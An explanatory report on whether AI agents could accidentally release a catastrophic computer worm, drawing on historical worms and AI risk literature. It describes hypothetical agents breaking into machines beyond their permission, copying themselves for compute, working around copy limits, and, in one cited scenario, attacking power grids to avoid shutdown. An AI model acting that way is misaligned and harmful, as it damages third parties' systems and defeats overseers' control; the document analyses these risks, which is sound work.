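# Could an AI system create a catastrophic computer virus by accident?

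## What would count as an AI creating a catastrophic virus by accident?

A computer virus, in everyday speech, is a harmful program that copies itself between computers. People have written such programs for decades, usually intending damage but occasionally not, as with the Morris worm of 1988. AI systems now write software too, and some of them run it on live computers with little supervision. The worry is that one of them could write or release self-copying code that does enormous harm that nobody involved intended.

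Suppose a company asks an AI agent to install an update on its four hundred office computers before Monday. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or the internet. Handling the machines one at a time is slow, so the agent writes a small program that installs the update, looks for neighbouring machines that lack it, and copies itself onto them. A few dozen machines reject the agent's password, so the agent gets in through a flaw it has found in their remote-management software. By Sunday evening all four hundred computers have the update, and the agent reports success.

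But the office network is connected to a supplier's network, and the program doesn't check whether a computer belongs to the company. It copies itself to the supplier's computers, and from there to those of the supplier's other customers. The update removes an old component that the office no longer needs but many of these other computers still do, and those computers fail to start the next time they are restarted.

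Security people would call this program a worm, because it travels between machines over a network without a person's help. They often reserve "virus" for a narrower category, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes as code that inserts itself into another program and cannot run without that host. In everyday usage, "virus" covers both. For a very large outbreak, worms are the kind to worry about, since they can spread without anyone opening a file.

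The code that gets the agent past the locked machines is an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Exploits vary widely in power. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, defines an "elite exploit" as one that needs no action by the victim, lets an outsider run any code remotely, gives them at least administrator rights, and works on more than 10 million systems. The exploit in the story would qualify only if the office's remote-management software were that widely used and the flaw that serious.

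A worm's payload is whatever it does besides spreading. Here the payload is the removal of the old component, which is maintenance on the company's own machines but sabotage on anyone else's. If every copy also checked in with the agent's server for further updates, the affected machines would form a botnet, a group of compromised computers under common control, even though no one had meant to build one. If the company had confined the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with no connection to outside systems, the program could not have spread beyond it unless the agent found a way out.

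The worm in the story is fixed code that does the same thing on every computer it reaches. A worm can also be steered by an AI model, in which case it need not depend on a single weakness. Scientific American reported in 2026 on researchers who built one around a freely downloadable model, inside an isolated virtual environment. An AI agent might even install a working copy of itself on another machine, which is called self-replication. An accident could involve any of these, though the fixed program is the simplest and requires the least from the computers it reaches.

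### Whose intention counts

Nobody at the company or at the firm that built the agent wanted to hurt the supplier, so the outbreak was an accident. It counts as one even though the agent broke into some of those machines deliberately, because the test is what the people intended. If someone had used the agent to cause this harm on purpose, the same outbreak would be misuse.

| Case | What the person wanted | What the AI system was doing | In the story |
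|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm | Carrying out the order | An employee tells the agent to wreck the supplier's computers |
| AI with its own ends | A harmless task | Pursuing harm, power or survival for itself | The agent spreads copies so that nobody can switch it off |
| Harmful shortcut | A harmless task | Finishing the task by a harmful step | The agent breaks into machines that had refused it |
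| Plain fault | A harmless task | Finishing the task, with no harm in view | A check that should halt the copying doesn't work |

Harmful shortcuts and plain faults are accidents in the strict sense. Harm from an AI pursuing its own goals is a borderline case, because no person wanted that harm either. The case for expecting it depends on claims about what goals AI systems acquire, whereas a shortcut requires only an agent that puts finishing its task ahead of staying within its limits. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. An agent might copy itself to a second machine so that a crash won't interrupt its work, which is a shortcut, or to avoid being switched off, which is a goal of its own. The logs might be identical in both cases.

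A fault can occur even if the AI has no goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how OpenAI researchers, while cleaning up some code, accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a model. They wanted the model to produce uplifting text, but overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead, and nobody stopped it.

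In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind classify these cases differently. They use "misalignment" for any case in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, interpreting "knowingly" very broadly, and "mistakes" for cases in which the system didn't know. Under these definitions, the harmful shortcut and the AI with its own ends both count as misalignment, and only the plain fault is a mistake. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. They note that testing and similar practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.

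That is a fair argument about faults, but Shah and colleagues use "severe" to mean significant harm to humanity, and they concede that such a high bar explains part of the good record. A $10 billion outbreak would do much less harm than that. The argument also gives little reassurance about shortcuts. For a system that knowingly does what its developer wouldn't want, they recommend the precautions that a security team would take against an untrusted insider.

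The AI researcher Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the word "accident" absolves the people who develop and deploy the technology, when they should have known better and some of them surely did. He added that a known side effect is not an accident. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that people get blamed for accidents all the time. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, made the same point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and Krueger conceded the point was a good one. He still objected to sorting all AI risk into accident or misuse, and Byrnes agreed on that.

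Defining an accident by intent still works despite this objection, as long as "accident" is not taken to mean that nobody was at fault. If the company's engineers had asked for a boundary check and a manager had dropped it to meet the Monday deadline, the outbreak would be an accident and the manager would be at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, similarly complain that talk of accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside its competitors.

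Some cases are hard to classify. NotPetya, a worm that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, did severe damage around the world although its makers had tried to confine it to one country. It still counts as misuse because they intended harm. If researchers deliberately built a dangerous worm for a laboratory study and then lost control of it, its escape would be an accident because they never meant to release it.

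### How much damage makes a catastrophe

Published thresholds for catastrophic damage differ by a factor of 100. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Its definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it covers some accidents as well as misuse. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage. Halstead and Righetti, who compare the two thresholds, asked the experts and forecasters in their survey about worm attacks costing at least $10 billion. That is a sensible threshold for "catastrophic", partly because a worm has already caused that much damage.

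Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and that WannaCry, another 2017 worm, cost about $1 billion. They think worst-case versions of either could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. These figures are imprecise, since Halstead and Righetti found many earlier estimates of worm damage unreliable, and their own leave out costs that are hard to price, such as harm to health or to relations between states. Still, damage on the order of $10 billion has a precedent. Anyone who argues that an accident could cause that much has to show that an AI system could do unintentionally something close to what people have already done on purpose.

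A collapse of essential services, in which power, hospitals or payments fail across a whole region and stay down, is a different kind of event. *What is California's AI safety law?*, Brookings' explainer on SB 53, includes attacks on power grids and financial systems among its examples. A worm that wipes office computers would not necessarily cause such a collapse. Halstead and Righetti see elite exploits as the main bottleneck for worms that destroy data, whereas attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of capabilities. A determined attacker can assemble those capabilities, but in an accident they would have to come together by chance, or the same result would have to come about another way, such as through software that many utilities and banks share. Anyone arguing that this could happen also has to explain why backups and manual operation would not keep the service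 running until engineers repaired it.

Human extinction would require even more. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider viruses with some narrow AI ability, far short of general intelligence. They think such a virus could cause a global catastrophe if the hardware it affected were spread across the world, or could act across the world, as nuclear weapon control systems can. For extinction, they imagine an attack that reaches billions of sophisticated robots with a large degree of autonomy, which do not exist today. A worm destroys data and stops machines. To kill everyone, it would need control of machines that can kill, in enormous numbers or of enormous power. Evidence that a $10 billion accident could happen is therefore weak evidence that an accident could cause extinction.

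### Five links in a chain

At any scale, the claim is that an AI system produces self-copying code, and that the code leaves the place its user intended, spreads widely, does great damage, and is not stopped in time. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that real catastrophic accidents typically combine errors at several levels, from missing regulation and shortsighted management down to mistakes by programmers and operators. The sequence can stop at any step, and in the office story it could easily have stopped at the first. Most tasks give an agent no reason to write self-copying code, and a central server could have pushed the same update to all four hundred machines.

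Once the code existed, a sandbox or a closed connection to the supplier would have contained it. If it does get out, most other machines have different passwords and lack the old flaw, so most local accidents presumably stop there. To spread widely, the code needs either an elite-level exploit or a weakness that a great many machines share.

Wide spread doesn't guarantee great damage either. The Melissa worm of 1999 flooded networks with traffic but did no direct harm to data on the machines it infected. Halstead and Righetti consider damage from such flooding quicker and easier to repair than lost data. A deliberate attacker chooses a destructive payload, but in an accident the destruction has to be a side effect, as when the update removes a component that strangers' computers need.

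Stopping the code in time depends partly on luck. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry's code halted the attack after seven hours. Software makers can also issue a patch, an update that closes the flaw, but users take time to install it. Inside Privacy's article *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises that report's concern that AI agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for humans to step in before a failure does harm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that accidents in complex systems are close to inevitable, so organisations should concentrate on keeping them from cascading into catastrophes.

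Suppose each of the five links in the chain has a one in ten chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. Then one task in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, and a million tasks a year would produce ten catastrophes a year. These odds are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of tasks. The links are also correlated. An exploit that lets the code escape the office may also let it spread worldwide, so multiplying separate estimates for the two steps as if they were independent gives too low a figure. Shared defences reduce the risk, because a patch for one common flaw can break the chain for many tasks at once.

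## Have people released destructive self-spreading code by accident?

People have accidentally released destructive self-spreading code several times, though no clear case has come close to $10 billion in damage. The best documented is the Morris worm of November 1988, which disabled thousands of computers even though its author designed it to go unnoticed. The most expensive worms on record were deliberate attacks, but their makers didn't fully control them either.

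### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he wrote a program to spread across the internet, which then connected university, government and military computers. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), written by a historian for Silicon Prairies, suggests that he wanted to measure the size of the network. Morris declined to speak to Cornell's investigating commission. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission's members suspected he may have had no explicit purpose at all.

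He released the worm on the evening of 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. It got into other machines by exploiting flaws in two common programs, by using arrangements that let users of one computer log in to another without a password, and by guessing passwords.

The Morris worm carried no destructive payload, and all the harm came from the number of copies. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) nevertheless calls it a "maliciously clever program". *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) compares three reverse-engineered versions of the code and concludes that it was "benign in intent". The worm wrote nothing to a computer's disk except what it needed to copy itself, and it sent no information back to its author.

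Morris had foreseen that danger. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and expose the worm, so he programmed the worm to look for an existing copy and leave if it found one. He worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He also expected people to shut down their computers every week or two, which would clear out any extra copies. This would work only if the worm reached each computer just a few times between shutdowns, but it reached them far more often.

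eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* blames this ratio as a fatal design flaw, but the code had other faults. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, worked from a reconstruction of the program and describes a slightly different check from the court's. A new copy began by attacking at least one other computer, and only then looked for a rival on its own machine. If it found one, the two copies in effect tossed a coin, and the loser marked itself for shutdown. One new copy in seven skipped the coin toss and became, in Seeley's word, "immortal". The losers also took a long time to stop, because they first went through several more rounds of password guessing and attacks. And since a new copy had no record of where its parent had been, it kept trying to infect the parent's machine again.

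To see how the copies pile up, suppose, using invented numbers, that 84 new copies arrive on one computer every hour. One in seven stays for good, which adds 12 an hour. The other 72 each take half an hour to shut down, so 36 of them are running at any moment.

| Hours since first infection | Copies that have arrived | Staying for good, with the original | Still shutting down | Total running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
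| 1 | 84 | 13 | 36 | 49 |
| 2 | 168 | 25 | 36 | 61 |
| 6 | 504 | 73 | 36 | 109 |

Dropping the one-in-seven rule would have held the total at 43, which is still a lot for one computer. Making the losing copies quit at once would have cut the total to 13 after an hour, but it would still have climbed to 73 after six. In a real outbreak, copies also arrive faster as more machines become infected, and each computer takes longer to shut copies down as it slows.

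According to Seeley's log, the worm reached the main machine in the University of Utah's computer science department at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. The machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 after half an hour and 16 by 10:01. At 10:06, 77 minutes after the worm arrived, the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms, but new ones pushed the load to 27 within about twenty minutes. He shut the machine down, and later that night the load reached 37 while he was still killing copies.

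Morris soon realised what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard. They eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived almost two days late because administrators had shut down a gateway on its route to keep the worm out. Researchers at Berkeley had worked out some emergency measures by early the next morning. Those also spread slowly, Spafford writes, because many sites had cut themselves off from the network.

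Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The commission traced that figure to an early rough estimate that it couldn't confirm, and would say only that the total was "surely in the thousands", according to a fuller copy of Meredith's article that the Usenet user comer (1989) posted in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, puts the network at over 60,000 computers, so the 6,000 figure may be little more than a guess that the worm reached one in ten.

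The commission also dismissed an industry association's damage estimate of $96 million as "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". The court recorded costs ranging from $200 to more than $53,000 at each affected site. Even $96 million would be only about 1% of this report's $10 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

The commission found no evidence that Morris intended the worm to replicate uncontrollably, but it accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It thought many students could have written such a worm if they had known about the flaws. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* summed up the findings by describing the worm as neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal. A federal jury convicted Morris, and he got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The appeal court upheld the conviction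 because the law required proof that he meant to break into the computers, but not that he meant to damage them.

Later that November, government and university experts met to review the outbreak. The defence had depended on a few people who happened to have each other's phone numbers, and the experts concluded that somebody needed to be in charge of responding to the next one. This led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Silicon Prairies, it began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security.

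### Helpful programs that got out of hand

The Morris worm had a harmless predecessor in 1975. John Walker, a programmer who worked on Univac mainframes, had written ANIMAL, a guessing game that learned to identify animals by asking questions. Other users kept requesting copies, so he added a routine called PERVADE, which copied the game into every directory the player had access to. People carried it between sites on tapes, and it turned up at companies that had never asked for it. An anonymous reader of security expert Schneier's blog (2026), who first heard the story from an engineer at Univac's parent company, Sperry Rand, says the program got into Sperry's own buildings and the company then adopted the method to distribute fixes for its operating system. This account is weak evidence for Sperry's part in the story, though the program's spread is well known.

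Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built worms between 1979 and 1981 to do useful work on idle machines. In a 1982 article, John Shoch and Jon Hupp described leaving a small worm running overnight on a few computers and returning to find about 100 crashed machines around the building. Their best guess was that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Each time it loaded onto a computer, the computer crashed, and the worm then looked for another machine to replace the one it had lost. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with an emergency measure they had built in, a network message that made every copy quit.

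Welchia, a worm that an unknown programmer released in August 2003, is closer to the office update described earlier. Another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia infected computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch for it. Its author had set it to remove itself at the start of 2004. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic swamped networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and it disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Nobody knows for certain whether the author meant well, although it is hard to see another reason for installing the patch.

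### Attacks that went further than planned

Makers of hostile worms have misjudged them too. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was a sabotage program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and its payload acted only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Yet the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The worm did little to most of these machines because its makers had restricted the payload. Halstead and Righetti came across a damage figure of $2.9 billion for Stuxnet, but they couldn't find its source and don't believe it.

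The criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, wanted a botnet they could make money from. The worm infected about 10 million systems, which attracted so much attention from security researchers that the group never dared to use it for a major attack.

NotPetya did far more harm outside its target than either of them. Russia released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Other victims included multinationals such as Maersk, Merck and FedEx, and even companies in Russia.

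The usual damage figure of $10 billion comes from a former White House adviser, who published no calculations. Crosignani and colleagues, whose study Halstead and Righetti review, reach a similar figure with a better method. Eight large companies reported $1.8 billion in costs, and Crosignani and colleagues estimate that those companies' customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits. The total may be too high, because competitors will have picked up some of the lost business, or too low, because it leaves out hospitals, government agencies and every company in Ukraine.

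Ukraine's finance minister put the country's losses at 0.5 per cent of GDP, or about $560 million. On these figures, more than nine-tenths of the measured cost of the attack on Ukraine fell on other countries. Dollar figures understate the harm to Ukraine because incomes are lower there, and a Ukrainian official said that about a tenth of the country's computers failed in one day. Still, Halstead and Righetti think a substantial fraction of the economic damage may have been accidental. How much of it was accidental depends on what the attackers foresaw. They must have known that foreign companies with offices in Ukraine might use the accounting software, but they presumably didn't want to hit Russian firms.

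WannaCry, a month earlier, may have been both released and stopped by accident. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea. Before doing so, each copy tried to contact a meaningless web address, and it would shut down if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address, so the copies carried on. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it to track the infections. Copies of the worm then began getting an answer and shutting down, which he hadn't expected. The makers probably wanted the worm to shut down when analysts were studying it, and didn't realise that anyone could stop it by registering the address.

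Because of flaws in the code, Hutchins also suspects that WannaCry got out before its makers had finished it. It infected about 230,000 systems. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did $1 billion in damage, well below the $4 billion and $8 billion that others quote. Both higher figures come from the cyber insurance company Cyence, and Halstead and Righetti couldn't find the calculations behind them.

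### A mass failure without a worm

A software accident can cost billions of dollars even if the code doesn't copy itself. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for software that protects Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so when the update made it fail, the whole computer crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Meanwhile, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

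The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is about half of the NotPetya estimate, even though the update was meant to protect people. The update didn't have to spread itself, because customers had already given CrowdStrike access to their machines. CrowdStrike also knew where the update had gone and could withdraw it, which someone who releases a worm usually can't do. The incident is mainly relevant to an accidental worm's payload, because it shows that code nobody wrote to be destructive can still put millions of computers out of action if it fails in the wrong part of the system.

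### Release, speed and reach

A worm can get out before anyone means to release it, copy itself faster than its author expected, or spread to machines its author never meant to infect.

| Worm | What its makers wanted | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL, 1975 | To save the trouble of sending out copies of a game | It reached other companies | Reach |
| Xerox PARC, about 1980 | Useful work on idle machines | A bad copy crashed about 100 computers | Reach |
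| Morris, 1988 | Wide but unnoticed spread | Copies piled up on each machine | Speed |
| Welchia, 2003 | Apparently, to repair Windows computers | Its traffic swamped networks | Speed |
| Conficker, 2008 | A profitable botnet | It grew too conspicuous to use | Reach |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Damage to one Iranian plant | It reached computers in other countries | Reach |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransom money | It may have escaped early | Release, unconfirmed |
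| NotPetya, 2017 | Damage to Ukraine | Most of the measured cost fell elsewhere | Reach |

The evidence for accidental release is weak. WannaCry is the only candidate in the table, and the case for it depends on one researcher's reading of the code. In all the other cases, somebody chose to let the program spread and was wrong about what would happen. The office agent made the same kind of mistake, because it intended its program to spread, but not to the supplier.

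A worm's speed is hard to predict because it depends on how thousands of copies interact. Morris's rule would have been nearly harmless if the worm had reached each computer seven times between shutdowns, since that would have added only one copy. A trial on two or three machines might not have revealed the problem.

Mistakes can also make a worm less harmful. WannaCry's off switch is the famous example. Another is SirCam, an email worm from 2001 whose destructive code didn't work properly because of a bug. An accidental worm would have at least as many bugs, and some of them would presumably stop it from spreading at all.

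### How many major worms were accidents?

Halstead and Righetti reviewed the motives behind 17 major worms from between 1998 and 2023, using a list by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Each worm on the list affected a significant number of companies and, according to at least one public source, did more than $800 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti give "accidental" as a possible aim for only one of the 17 (about 6 per cent), the Melissa worm of 1999. Its author claimed that he hadn't intended the damage, and they aren't sure whether to believe him.

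The true share could be higher, because nobody knows the motive behind five of the worms. Halstead and Righetti see no way that these could have made money, and assume that their creators wanted either to cause destruction or to show off their skill. But one of the five, SQL Slammer, had no destructive payload and did its damage purely by flooding networks, so it could also have been an experiment that got out of hand. If all five were accidents, the share would rise to 6 in 17, or 35 per cent, though SirCam's destructive code makes that unlikely. Some worms released to show off may also count as accidents. Authorities suspected that the creator of Sasser, a 2004 worm without a destructive payload, released it to prove his skill. If he intended no harm, Sasser was an accident in the same sense as Morris's worm.

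The list itself is weak evidence. It starts too late to include Morris, and it omits Welchia. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised if the damage figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high, so some of the 17 may not belong on it. Melissa's author admitted to causing just over $80 million in damage, but one of the list's sources gives a figure of more than $1 billion.

Even an exact share would be a poor guide to AI accidents, because it depends on how many people were attacking computers at the time. If there had been fewer attackers in 2003, the same number of accidents would have made up a larger share. The number of accidents per year is more useful. If accidents happen at a steady rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. The list covers 26 years, so even if none of its worms was an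 accident, the record is consistent with a rate of up to 3/26, or roughly one major accident every nine years.

That limit applies only to people under the conditions of those years. Major worms became rare after 2005 because they became much harder to write. Email filters improved, and when Microsoft made updates the default on Windows XP, the share of users who were up to date rose from 5 to 90 per cent. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took one person roughly two weeks to write. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work at the skill level of state hackers. A curious student is therefore much less likely to cause a worldwide outbreak today, and most people who could do it know what they are building. We can't tell from the record how often accidents would happen if that skill became common among people, or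 AI systems, that were trying to do something else.

ANIMAL, the PARC worm, Morris's worm and probably Welchia were written for harmless reasons, and all of them did things their authors hadn't planned. They don't show how often such programs go wrong, though, because they are the ones people remember. PARC's researchers ran other worms without trouble, and there must be many small self-copying programs that worked as intended and that nobody wrote about. For an AI agent, we lack an even more basic number, which is how often it would write self-copying code without being asked.

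## Why might an AI system do this without anyone meaning it?

An AI agent could end up spreading code in at least five ways without anyone wanting harm. It might need more machines to finish its job, or it might mistake a real network for a test. Someone might build a tool that copies itself within limits, and the limits might fail. A research prototype might escape. Agents might also keep passing an instruction to one another until nobody can tell who wrote it.

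### Warnings from before the chatbots

In the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*, the diplomat Joelle Jenny explains an early version of this worry, a scenario she contributed to the Forum's 2018 Global Risks Report. In it, the owners of programs that tidy up computer systems give them more and more freedom, for example to work across a whole supply chain. The owners also let the programs hide from antivirus software, then copy themselves, and finally rewrite their own code. The copies begin to differ, the ones that spread best become common, and they fill up memory and bandwidth like weeds growing over an old building. Jenny expected this to clog the internet but didn't expect it to end the world.

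Her story depends on owners granting all those permissions. The permission to hide is odd because the maker of a legitimate tool can ask antivirus companies to list it as trusted.

Around the same time, Turchin and Denkenberger classified AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes them. Apart from deliberate attackers, their categories include people who make mistakes, people who accept a small risk of disaster for their own gain, AI systems with the wrong goals, and groups whose individually reasonable choices add up to a bad result. They thought researchers had neglected viruses with a little AI in them. They worried, among other things, that somebody might build such a virus as a weapon against one enemy and that it might later hit the whole world, "perhaps by accident".

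In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called AIs doing the wrong thing through "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design" a very large problem. He said this even though he dismissed the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do anything. He also thought it would be foolish to build robots that can easily reproduce themselves, just as it was foolish to bring rabbits to Australia, where they had no predators. Such a robot wouldn't need to be very intelligent, because reproducing fast enough would make up for surviving less well than a smarter one.

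Davis was talking about physical devices, which need materials and time to copy themselves. Software needs very little of either, so his point about speed applies even more strongly. But software does have predators, namely antivirus programs, patches and administrators.

### More machines would help

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, someone who wants to become a doctor has to pass exams, even if they don't care about exams for their own sake. Computing power is useful for almost any long job, so agents with very different tasks might all try to get more of it.

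A job that takes 100 days on one machine takes one day on 100 machines if it divides neatly into parts. Spare copies also protect the job against crashes. If each machine has a 10 per cent chance of failing before the job is done, and the failures are independent, the chance that three machines all fail is 0.1 per cent. An agent can work out these advantages without caring about its own survival.

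In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI system working out how to reach a goal sets itself subgoals, and that pursuing one of these can do massive harm even if the people who set the original goal asked for nothing harmful. In one of his examples, an AI uses most of the planet as a giant computer for some task. Bengio has superintelligent systems in mind, but a much less capable agent could take over a few hundred badly protected computers.

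In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described a more detailed scenario, with a model about as capable as he expected to see in 2030. Its developers have trained it to look things up when a task calls for it. A curious user asks it to collect everything it can find about physics. It stops after a handful of facts, so the user coaxes it into a loop and leaves it running for several weeks. A language model's next step depends on the text so far, which is now a long record of the model gathering information. In Steinhardt's scenario, that record makes the habit of gathering information stronger than the model's safety training. More computing power would let the model gather information faster, so it breaks into machines with suitable chips and runs thousands of copies of itself. Eventually it attacks power grids and communication networks to stop people from shutting it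 down.

The user only wanted physics facts, so the break-ins are a harmful shortcut. The attack on the power grid is closer to the borderline case of an AI with its own goals, because by then the model is trying to keep itself running. One reader objected that continuing a pattern explains why a model would keep looking things up, but not why it would invent a method, hacking, that appears nowhere in the pattern. This is a good objection to Steinhardt's mechanism, but it doesn't affect the broader argument, because an agent that plans towards a goal can come up with new methods and doesn't need weeks in a loop to do it.

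Steinhardt also asked computer systems engineers about running the copies on hijacked home computers. They thought a large model would run about 1,000 times less efficiently there than on specialised chips, and might take a second or more to produce each fragment of a word. They considered smaller data centres a more plausible target. A small model could run on more kinds of device. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quotes a warning from the AI company Anthropic that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. There would be no central place to switch off copies spread across such devices.

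The weakest premise is that acquiring extra machines remains worthwhile. Most tasks end, and the office agent has no use for more computers once all four hundred have the update. An agent that needs more computing power can also often just ask for it. But Steinhardt's user asked for *all* the information in a field, and another machine would always help with a task like that. So this route to a large outbreak seems to require both an open-ended task and an agent that can't get the resources it needs with permission.

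### Mistaking a real network for a test

AI companies test how well their agents can hack by having them break into made-up networks. An agent that has seen many such networks has some reason to think the next one is made up too.

An agent could mistake a real network for a simulation if nearly all the networks it has worked on were simulated. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 of every 1,000 were. If the agent then notices something ten times as common on real networks, such as a messy set of customer records, the probability that this network is real rises from 0.1 per cent to only about 1 per cent. Test designers also try to make simulations realistic, so that agents behave as they would in real use. The more they succeed, the less such clues help to tell the two apart. An agent need not calculate any of this explicitly, because training on simulated networks could leave it in the habit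 of treating networks as simulated.

The agent also needs a connection to real computers, which it would have if someone set up the test badly. In a list of complaints included in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company told Congress that incidents in which its Claude models hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. He says the company later walked this back. A misconfigured test would explain how an agent reached real computers, but to explain why it attacked them, we also need to know what it thought they were.

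A worm made of fixed code would keep spreading even if the agent realised a minute after releasing it that the network was real. But the premise that the agent would release a worm at all seems the most likely to be false, except in exercises where the goal is to spread through a network. In a typical hacking exercise, the goal is to gain access to a particular machine or file, and an agent can usually do that without writing anything that spreads by itself.

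### A copying limit that doesn't hold

Sometimes people want a program to copy itself. Welchia's programmer apparently wanted to patch strangers' computers, and a company might want a lawful version that patches every machine on its own network. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested releasing defensive AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. The safety of these programs depends on limits such as which machines they may enter, how many copies they may make and when they must stop.

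If the mistake is in the original program, every copy has it. Suppose the office agent's program checks whether a computer belongs to the company, but wrongly accepts any machine it reaches through the company's own connections. In a trial inside the office, the check is always right because every machine there belongs to the company, and it first gives a wrong answer when the program reaches the supplier's computers.

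Rare faults also matter when there are many copies. If a limit fails in one copy out of 10,000, and the tool makes 10,000 copies, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

If the faulty copy passes on its fault, its descendants can spread where the other copies can't, and may come to outnumber them. This is how Jenny's weeds evolve. Steinhardt described a similar process in a scenario about a government's cyberattack. The attacking model makes smaller versions of itself to fit weaker computers, the shrinking damages the part that restricts it to its target, and the unrestricted versions take over. That would be misuse, since the government wanted to do harm, but a patching agent that shrank itself might lose its limits in the same way. An ordinary program is much less likely to evolve like this, because computers copy files almost perfectly and a damaged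 program usually crashes, as the one at Xerox apparently did.

*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) is a work of fiction about an agent that improves its own code. Its developers add a routine that at first stops it from running extra copies of itself by producing an error whenever it tries. But fixing errors is part of the agent's job, so it treats this one as a bug and gets help from another AI model to work around it. A developer notices the next day when she finds far too many test results in the database, and more keep arriving after she turns off the server.

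The design fault in the story is believable. If a safety limit looks just like an ordinary malfunction, an agent whose job is to repair malfunctions may repair it. But the story is fiction, not evidence, and von Wendt said in the comments that the group picked this scenario because few people had described it, not because it was the most likely.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the tool would work on the next network. Its owner's passwords normally wouldn't work there, so it would have to get in through a security flaw, as Welchia did, or have a password that works at many companies, as an IT contractor might.

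### An experiment that gets out

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI by who was responsible, whether they were acting together, and whether they meant to cause harm. One of its six types covers AI whose impact is bigger than its makers expected. In one fictional example, a social media company builds a program that writes hate speech as training examples for a filter. The filter works well, but the generator then leaks onto the internet. A worm built to test a network's defences could escape in the same way.

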